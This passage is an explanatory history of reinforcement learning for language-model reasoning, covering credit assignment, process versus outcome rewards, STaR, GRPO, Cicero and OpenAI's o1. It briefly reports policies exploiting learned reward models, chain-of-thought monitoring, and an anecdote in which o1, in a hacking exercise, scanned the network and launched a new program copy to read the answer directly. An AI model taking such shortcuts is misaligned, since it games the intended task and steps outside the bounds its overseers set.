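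Learning is still possible. Useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so mistakes in credit tend to cancel out over many attempts. But the signal gets noisier as more tokens share one score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, estimates that an answer takes about 500 tokens for a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

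A common remedy in RL is a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial attempt. If the prediction jumps after a certain step, that step was probably a good one. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, relies on a value model. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that such predictions are especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise what it wrote earlier. A value model is also usually about as large as the policy, which adds to the memory and compute needed for training. DeepSeek instead used GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question and needs no value model. But GRPO does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer.

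Developers can also reward each reasoning step, which is called process supervision. Early experiments compared this with rewarding only the final answer (outcome supervision). Process supervision shows more precisely which steps deserve credit, but somebody has to judge every step.

Long answers also give a model more chances to go wrong. At 95% reliability per step, the success rate falls from 36% on a 20-step task to 0.6% on a 100-step task. A group of 16 attempts at the longer task has only a 9% chance of containing a success. Compounding errors therefore make reward sparse even for a model that is competent at each step.

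A model that corrects its own mistakes can escape much of this. If the model catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the reliability of each step rises from p to:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and corrects 80% of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 37%. Models in 2023 could not reliably correct their own errors.

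R1 showed that large-scale RL could work well with one reward per answer, so precise credit assignment was less essential than many researchers had assumed. But imprecise credit assignment is still a limitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes credit assignment for individual tokens as an active research problem, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls credit assignment the core bottleneck.

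### Tree search over text

Many researchers had hoped that search like AlphaGo's would make language models more reliable. Go suits this kind of search because each move is a natural unit to search over, and the board position contains nearly all the information needed to evaluate it.

Go has roughly 10²⁴ possible sequences of ten moves. Text has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, given a vocabulary of 50,000, and ten tokens may not finish a sentence. A good language model rules out most of these sequences, just as AlphaGo's network ruled out most moves. But the program must still estimate which partial answers are promising, and DeepSeek's attempts failed at this step.

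*DeepSeek-R1* describes two unsuccessful approaches from early in the project. One used a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found three problems with it:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- The policy learns to exploit the process reward model, as it does any learned reward model, and retraining takes more computation and complicates the process.

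The process reward model ranked finished answers well and could help guide a search, but DeepSeek judged that its benefits in large-scale RL were small compared with the extra computation it required.

DeepSeek's other unsuccessful approach was Monte Carlo tree search, modeled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps for the search to use as units. A value model guided the search towards answers, and DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the results. DeepSeek planned to repeat this process so that better models would produce better searches, as in AlphaGo Zero.

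The loop did not keep improving the model. Because the number of possible continuations was huge, DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node of the tree, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Every step of the search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train, and DeepSeek could not get it to improve steadily on text as AlphaGo's value network had on Go.

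DeepSeek gives no scores for these failures, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be. It also cautions that they do not show that either approach cannot produce good reasoning models. It found that tree search could still improve answers after training if the value model was already good. Other researchers have since returned to tree search during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) divides an answer into chunks of 256 tokens and treats each chunk as one move, so a line of reasoning limited to 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves long. The researchers also tried chunks of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer chunks gave the tree fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

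What mostly eased the difficulty was the alternative of letting the model search within its own chain of thought.

### Few examples of reasoning in progress

To search in this way, a model has to notice that an approach is failing and try another. Pretraining text contains relatively few examples of this. A textbook solution goes straight from the problem to the answer, without the wrong turns its author may have taken. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, note that research papers also report the final idea and its supporting experiments but leave out failed attempts and much of the reasoning in between. They add that outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing parts, because only the researchers know the reasons for each step.

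Paying people to write out solutions only partly solves the problem. According to DeepSeek, human-written answers often leave out explicit reflection and checking, and training a model to imitate them may make it less likely to find better ways to reason.

Some researchers hoped that models could already correct themselves if asked. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on several models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using its review. It did this for up to two rounds, without being told whether it was right. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

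| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama 2 results come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions, but the direction was consistent. When Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the review prompt on Llama 2 and on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, the size of the drop varied, but no wording produced a gain.

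Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing answers that were already right, so revision could not lower its score. When they applied the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, because it could not reliably identify which of its answers were correct.

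Having several copies of a model debate one another did not solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds and wrote nine responses in total scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common of nine independent answers.

RL later eased this difficulty without worked examples, because it reinforces checking whenever checking leads to more correct answers. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's answers during training. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training, although the word counts can't show whether the checks worked.

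R1-Zero's base model may have had some examples to learn from, because its pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. These examples probably don't explain the whole effect. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B with RL, and its reasoning improved substantially even though it was released in August 2024, a month before o1.

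## What did the first experiments show, before September 2024?

Despite these difficulties, several research groups had some success on a smaller scale between 2022 and the summer of 2024. They trained language models on the models' own attempts at problems, favoring the attempts that reached the right answer. Most of these experiments used mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Meta's Cicero, a well-known system from the same period, combined a language model with RL in a very different way.

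### Language and planning in Diplomacy

Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Promises are not binding, so a program has to plan well and persuade people to cooperate. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built Cicero. Noam Brown, a co-author, later worked on o1.

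Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a separate language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, that wrote messages. Meta used RL only for the planner. Self-play alone would not have been enough, because a program that practices only with copies of itself can settle on habits that human allies do not share. An earlier self-play program of Meta's was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people. Cicero's planner therefore predicted each player's policy π by assuming that the player tries to maximize:

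U = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

- u(π) is the expected value of the policy, given what the other players do.
- τ is the policy that a model trained to imitate people predicts from the board and the conversation.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.
- λ sets how closely the prediction stays to ordinary human play.

A similar penalty kept the planner's own self-play close to human behavior. During a game, the planner gave the language model an "intent", a list of moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model then wrote a message that fit those moves, which it had learned to do from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of the model's unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that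 was given neither the intent nor the state of the game.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The result showed that a language model and an RL-trained planner could work together on a hard task. But the language model only imitated people, and the planner was as specialized as AlphaGo, since it could plan only moves in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the planner could not even use intents to make the language model ask a question or explain an action. To apply the design to algebra, Meta would have had to build a new planner and a new kind of intent.

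### Learning from attempts that came out right

Eight months before Cicero, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had applied a simple form of RL to the language model itself. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions. The loop has five steps:

1. The researchers prompt the model with a few worked examples, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set.
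2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. If the model arrives at that answer, they keep the reasoning but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. They train the original model to imitate everything they kept.
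5. The newly trained model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

In step 4 the researchers always go back to the original model, because training the same copy round after round could make it overfit, or learn the training questions too specifically.

Without the hints, STaR is close to the policy-gradient rule with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline. Wrong attempts then have a weight of zero, which is the same as deleting them, and correct attempts have a weight of one, so the model is trained to imitate them. This makes the method easy to run with ordinary training software, but the model learns nothing directly from its failures. The hints get around that limit by letting the model train on questions it could not yet have solved.

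Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3, about 30 times as large, that had been trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, STaR more than tripled the score of the untrained model but still failed nine questions in ten. The hints made the most difference in a separate test on adding long numbers. Without them, the model learned to add numbers of a given length only once it could add shorter ones, whereas with them it learned several lengths at once. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under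 1% to 32% in a single round.

STaR has to start from a model that already has some ability. It did not work with GPT-2 even on arithmetic, which supports Brown's later remark that this kind of training would have done almost nothing for that model. STaR also works poorly where guessing often succeeds. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so about a fifth of random guesses are right, and some of the reasoning that the filter kept was circular. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, then asserted that one option had it without explaining why.

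### Rewarding the answer or the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often language models reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice per outing, and the model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

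The DeepMind researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K in several ways. For RL, they used a loop like STaR's, in which the model imitates its own best attempts. They picked the best attempts either by checking the final answer or by using one of two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model learns from people's judgments of each step. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column covers only solutions with a correct final answer.

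| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
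| Imitation, then RL with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then RL with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

RL on final answers almost matched imitation of human solutions in final-answer accuracy, although it needed only the answer to each question, typically one to four tokens, rather than a written solution of hundreds. But its solutions contained many more faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. For the first row, the estimate ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see an error.

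The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at spotting faulty steps. Its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that the result may not hold in other fields, where bad steps lead to bad results less reliably than in mathematics.

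Six months later, OpenAI reached a different conclusion. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that process supervision was clearly better. The lead author is the same Hunter Lightman who later worked on o1. OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and trained a process reward model on the labels. The model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct:

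score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pₜ is the estimated probability that step t is correct. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.99, the solution scores about 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.09.

A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions grew. The same pattern appeared on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen during pretraining. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

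These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison uneven. The researchers repeated it with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers so that every small model could train on the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. Part of its advantage arose because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even when it reached that answer through faulty reasoning.

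Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ mainly because of the amount of supervision. DeepMind's process reward model learned from 1,560 labeled solutions, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI's. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches the DeepMind result, and process supervision did better as the data grew. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. Most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake, so finding out where an attempt failed is much more informative than finding out only that it failed.

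The OpenAI study also didn't use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions. It tested only how well reward models could choose among those solutions. The results were therefore strong evidence that process supervision helps select answers, but much weaker evidence that it helps train a policy. DeepSeek later gave up on process rewards in large-scale RL, partly because the policy learned to exploit them.

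### Repeating the loop on harder problems

By the end of 2023 it was still unclear whether a loop like STaR's would help larger models on harder problems. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried it on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. A program checked the final answers or ran tests on the code. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and trained the original model on them. The newly trained model then wrote the next batch of solutions.

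They left out STaR's hints. In early trials, giving the model the answer had produced many more solutions that reached it by faulty reasoning.

The loop raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller version of PaLM 2 and by 6.3 for the largest one. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The larger model gained slightly more on both, although it started from a higher score. This was encouraging because an earlier study of a similar method on GSM8K had found that gains shrank as models grew.

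The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones. The researchers took about 5,000 MATH questions and trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each, and another on a single correct solution to each that the model had written. The second copy did better, possibly because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write and so are easier for it to learn from.

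But most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, a second round made the results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, so the models were probably overfitting to a small set of questions. More rounds still helped somewhat, because a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

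To look for effects outside the training problems, Singh and colleagues also tested the model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person. Training on MATH caused no major drop on any task, and it improved the overall score when the model wrote out a chain of thought, which was a modest early sign of transfer.

### RL algorithms and the limits of exploration

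The loops in these studies generate a large batch of attempts, filter it and then train. Policy-gradient methods instead update the model continually, and they also make wrong answers less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, GRPO, which DeepSeek later used for R1. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. A reward model that had learned from whether answers were correct scored the answers.

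GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also helped on a Chinese test of elementary mathematics (84.6% to 88.8%), although all the RL questions were in English. At the time, 51.7% on MATH was close to GPT-4's 52.9%. Most of that accuracy came from earlier stages of training. DeepSeek had collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and pretraining on them raised the base model's MATH score to 36.2%, above that of Google's Minerva, a mathematics model 77 times as large. Training on worked solutions then added about 11 points, and RL added about five.

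Shao and colleagues compared ways of training a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same kind of data. Training on fresh attempts from the current model worked much better in the long run than training on attempts collected once at the start. GRPO did better still, which they attribute to the way it penalizes wrong answers and varies the size of the reward. Scoring each step also beat scoring only the whole answer.

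To find out what RL had changed, the researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and the accuracy of a majority vote over k attempts. RL improved the majority vote but not pass@k. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. The majority vote is wrong, but 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. If training raises the share of right answers to 60%, the vote becomes correct while pass@64 hardly changes. Shao and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, and had probably not improved its underlying ability.

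A month later, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared several algorithms on GSM8K, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Expert iteration is the general name for the loop of generating, filtering and retraining. Return-conditioned RL trains a model on steps labeled good or bad, then prompts it for good ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for a single attempt, and pass@96.

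| Method | 7B, one attempt | 13B, one attempt | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| PPO, extra rewards for steps | 43 | 50 | 71 | 81 |
| Return-conditioned RL | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |

The simplest method performed best, and extra rewards for matching the steps of a reference solution did not help PPO. Havrilla and colleagues offer two explanations. First, unlike many RL tasks, writing a solution involves no randomness from outside the model, so copying a successful attempt is a sound strategy and PPO's more careful updates offer less benefit. Second, the models explored very little. Pass@96 stopped rising early in training, and the models found few solutions that differed much from those they could produce after imitation alone,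 so PPO had little new to reinforce.

The three studies that measured pass@k disagreed about how much training improved it. Singh and colleagues found an improvement at every k they tried, though usually largest at k = 1. Havrilla and colleagues found some improvement that soon leveled off, and Shao and colleagues found none. Their starting points may explain part of the difference. Singh and colleagues compared the trained model with a base model, whereas Shao and colleagues began with a model already trained on many worked solutions, so RL may have had less to add.

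### Formal proofs and test-time compute

The most impressive result of the period came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's style of RL, and wrote its proofs in a formal language. A proof checker accepts such a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. This rules out correct answers with faulty reasoning, and gives mathematics something close to the fixed rules of Go. AlphaProof was the closest any system had come to the AlphaZero-like planning that Hassabis had described in February.

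The same strictness made AlphaProof narrow, because someone has to state each problem in the formal language before the system can work on it. The result made it more plausible that RL could take a language model to a very high level where the reward is perfect, but it provided little evidence about ordinary written reasoning.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how much a model can gain from extra computation while answering, known as test-time compute. They found that the best way to use it depends on how hard the question is for the model. Choosing the method to suit each question was more than four times as compute-efficient as best-of-n sampling. With the same total computation, a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model 14 times as large.

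That last result applied only to problems the small model could already solve some of the time, and RL has the same requirement. But the study gave developers a reason to consider longer thinking as an alternative to larger models.

### The evidence in August 2024

By September 2024, it was reasonable to believe that language models could improve by practicing on questions with known answers. Groups at Stanford, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Meta had all found this, using different models and algorithms. In each case the model generated its own attempts, and the training favored the correct ones. People had to supply questions and answers, but not a worked solution to every question.

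The case for general reasoning was much weaker. On MATH, RL improved scores by only about five or six percentage points. Almost all the evidence came from mathematics, apart from CommonsenseQA and some introductory programming. Only the results on BIG-Bench Hard suggested that the gains transferred to a wide range of other tasks.

The gains could plausibly have leveled off for either of two reasons. RL might only bring out what a model had already learned, in which case more RL would not help much. Or the experiments might have been too small. STaR, *DeepSeekMath* and the comparison by Havrilla and colleagues all used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek later saw no meaningful gain on AIME from RL on models of about that size. The answers were also short, and a limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room to abandon a failed approach and try another, so these experiments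 could hardly have shown whether RL would teach a model to do that. The published results had not settled the question when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

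## What did OpenAI's o1 show?

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. It scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. In earlier experiments, RL had added only five or six percentage points on MATH. The best results came from the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. Users could at first try only an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini.

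### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a large-scale RL algorithm that teaches the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". According to OpenAI, this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck.

The announcement also included two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem. One plot varied the amount of RL, and the other varied how long the model thought before answering. In both, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation:

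accuracy ≈ a + b · log C

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that differ between the two plots. Each doubling of C therefore adds about the same number of points. If a tenfold increase adds 20 points, the next 20 points take another tenfold increase, or a hundredfold in total. The trend has to flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Earlier training loops had improved models most in their first round, but the plots suggested that RL could keep improving a model for much longer. Brown told Sequoia Capital that this mattered more than what o1-preview could already do, because it gave developers a second, barely tried way to use computation.

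OpenAI did not say which RL algorithm it used, how it computed the reward, how large the model was or which subjects it trained on. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It did this partly because it might later want to monitor the chain of thought for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow its content rules, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage.

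Willison (2024) objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not read. OpenAI advised developers to allow about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts suited to o1, more than 20 times the limit for an entire answer in DeepSeek's first GRPO experiment.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), did include a few chains of thought. The researcher Ahmed El-Kishky went through one of them in an October talk with the same title. The prompt gave a scrambled string, said that it meant "Think step by step", and asked o1-preview to decode a second string. The model counted letters, considered anagrams and tried simple substitutions. It then found that each pair of letters stood for one letter, whose place in the alphabet was the average of the pair's. For example, "o" is the 15th letter and "y" the 25th,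 so "oy" stands for the 20th, "t". The model checked this rule on the rest of the example and used it to decode the second string.

### Results against GPT-4o

The table gives the main results from the announcement. Except in the second row, the percentages are for a single attempt.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
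| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on AIME, or 11.1 problems out of 15. GPT-4o's average was far lower, at 12% (1.8 problems) in the text of OpenAI's announcement and 9.3% in the appendix, a discrepancy OpenAI does not explain. OpenAI also said that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the US on this exam. That ranking was based on a score of 13.9, which o1 reached when it wrote 1,000 answers to each problem and a learned scoring function chose among them.

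On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored PhD experts whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. The gains over GPT-4o varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. One likely reason is that physics questions more often require a long calculation.

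The best evidence of breadth came from MMLU, where o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects. o1's overall score was less than three points higher, partly because GPT-4o already scored 88%. o1 did slightly worse on the test than o1-preview.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL. OpenAI generally ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute and did not say how o1's base model differed from GPT-4o. The plot of accuracy against training is better evidence of RL's effect, but it covers only AIME.

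### The first backtracking

Hunter Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. He told Sequoia Capital that the company had built "bespoke systems" for this. Then a model trained with the o1 method scored higher on the mathematics tests than any of them. The researchers read its chains of thought and saw that when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, step back and look for another approach. They called this backtracking. Lightman had not expected it from a model that just predicts one token after another.

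Brown said the team had spent a lot of time discussing how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. They decided to try letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and it began to do both without anyone designing these behaviors. In a launch video transcribed on VoiceTube, one researcher recalled being surprised that RL on the model's own chains of thought worked better than training on chains that people had written.

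These are recollections from people presenting a new product, and OpenAI published no scores for the bespoke mathematics systems. It did publish a comparison of this kind for programming, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI had trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. Its engineers also built a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

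1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also generated 256 test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the results of the tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that applied to human contestants.

This system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem and simply submitted the 50 that used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs. OpenAI reports that this behavior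 emerged from RL.

The hand-built procedure raised the weaker model's Codeforces rating from 1,807 to 2,214. But o3 reached 2,724 without it, which fits Sutton's argument for general methods. The comparison is not entirely fair, because o3 had much more training.

### How general were the gains?

Nearly all the tests in the announcement had definite answers. The main exception was a comparison on difficult open-ended prompts, in which human raters chose between anonymized answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. El-Kishky said in the October talk that reasoning did not help with personal writing and editing, or made the results slightly worse.

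Brown attributed this to answers in science and mathematics tending to be much easier to verify than to generate. But the choice of training problems could also explain the pattern. When someone at the talk asked why o1 was only good at mathematics, the researchers said "we prioritize STEM", meaning science, programming and mathematics. But they disputed the premise, pointing to higher scores on the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and on recent Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take in many subjects.

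The Advanced Placement exams were too new to be in the pretraining text, so o1 could not have memorized them, but it might still have been trained on similar questions during RL. Without a list of training subjects, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a gain came from training in that subject or carried over from another. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on some subjects, test it on others, and compare it with the same model before training, but OpenAI published no such experiment.

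The o1 models also did better than GPT-4o on some tasks other than exams. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o1-preview solved 8.1 percentage points more than GPT-4o, and o1 solved 8.6 points more than o1-preview. Software tests check these solutions, though, so this task still has a verifier. o1-preview also gave safe responses to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, so this improvement may not have come from practice on mathematics or code.

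El-Kishky also described a hacking exercise in which the model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, tried to fix the problem, and then found it could start a new copy of the program and read the answer directly. He called this useful behavior. The model was resourceful, but it got the answer without doing the intended task, as in reward hacking.

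The gains were not always obvious in everyday use. Willison quotes Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the models, as saying that strong results on AIME and GPQA do not necessarily mean users will notice an improvement. Even as a scientist, Wei found it hard to think of prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 succeeded, and he could grade the answer.

In February 2025, OpenAI introduced Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. Interconnects' *RL backlog* quotes the company as saying it trained the tool with the same RL methods as o1, on tasks that required browsing. So the method was not limited to exam questions, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because it involved further training on the new kind of task.

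### Guesses about how o1 worked

Because OpenAI withheld the details, researchers tried to infer them from the announcement and earlier work. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, considered four possibilities:

| Guess | How it would work | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | The model writes many chains of thought and trains on those that succeed | Simple, and successful in earlier studies | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself |
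| Process rewards | Scores for individual steps guide the model as it writes | Guidance on steps was known to help | May not be enough for planning |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | A program explores a tree of steps, and the model trains on the results | Great success in games | Costly and complex, and at odds with OpenAI's comments |
| Learning to correct | The model trains on texts in which a successful correction follows a failed attempt | Teaches correction directly | Complicated training and little evidence |

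During the autumn, Lambert changed his mind about how o1 worked. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he first proposed that it combined process rewards during training with search during use. He suggested that o1 wrote several possible continuations at each step and rated them. This would explain its high price and the plot of accuracy against thinking time, which seemed to require a setting that controlled how much the model searched. He also doubted that a language model could recover from its mistakes without something to grade its steps.

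In December, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) withdrew this guess. Lambert now thought that o1 wrote a single long chain of thought, and that OpenAI had trained it with a large amount of RL on problems with checkable answers. He showed that OpenAI could have made the plot without a search setting, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and calculating the accuracy of each group. He had also seen a hint of the same behavior in Tulu 3, an open model he worked on. When his team ran RL with verifiable rewards for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that".

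Later evidence mostly supports this second view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME 2024 without process rewards or tree search. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes o3's strategies to RL rather than human design. Neither source proves how OpenAI trained o1, and the second gives only a high-level overview. But they show that a model can learn to correct itself without specially written examples of correction. Of the four guesses, the first was closest, although R1-Zero also learned from its wrong answers.

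In December, Lambert still suspected that OpenAI used other language models to find errors in failed attempts and suggest a next step. R1-Zero worked without such help, so it was not essential, but OpenAI may still have used it.

### o3

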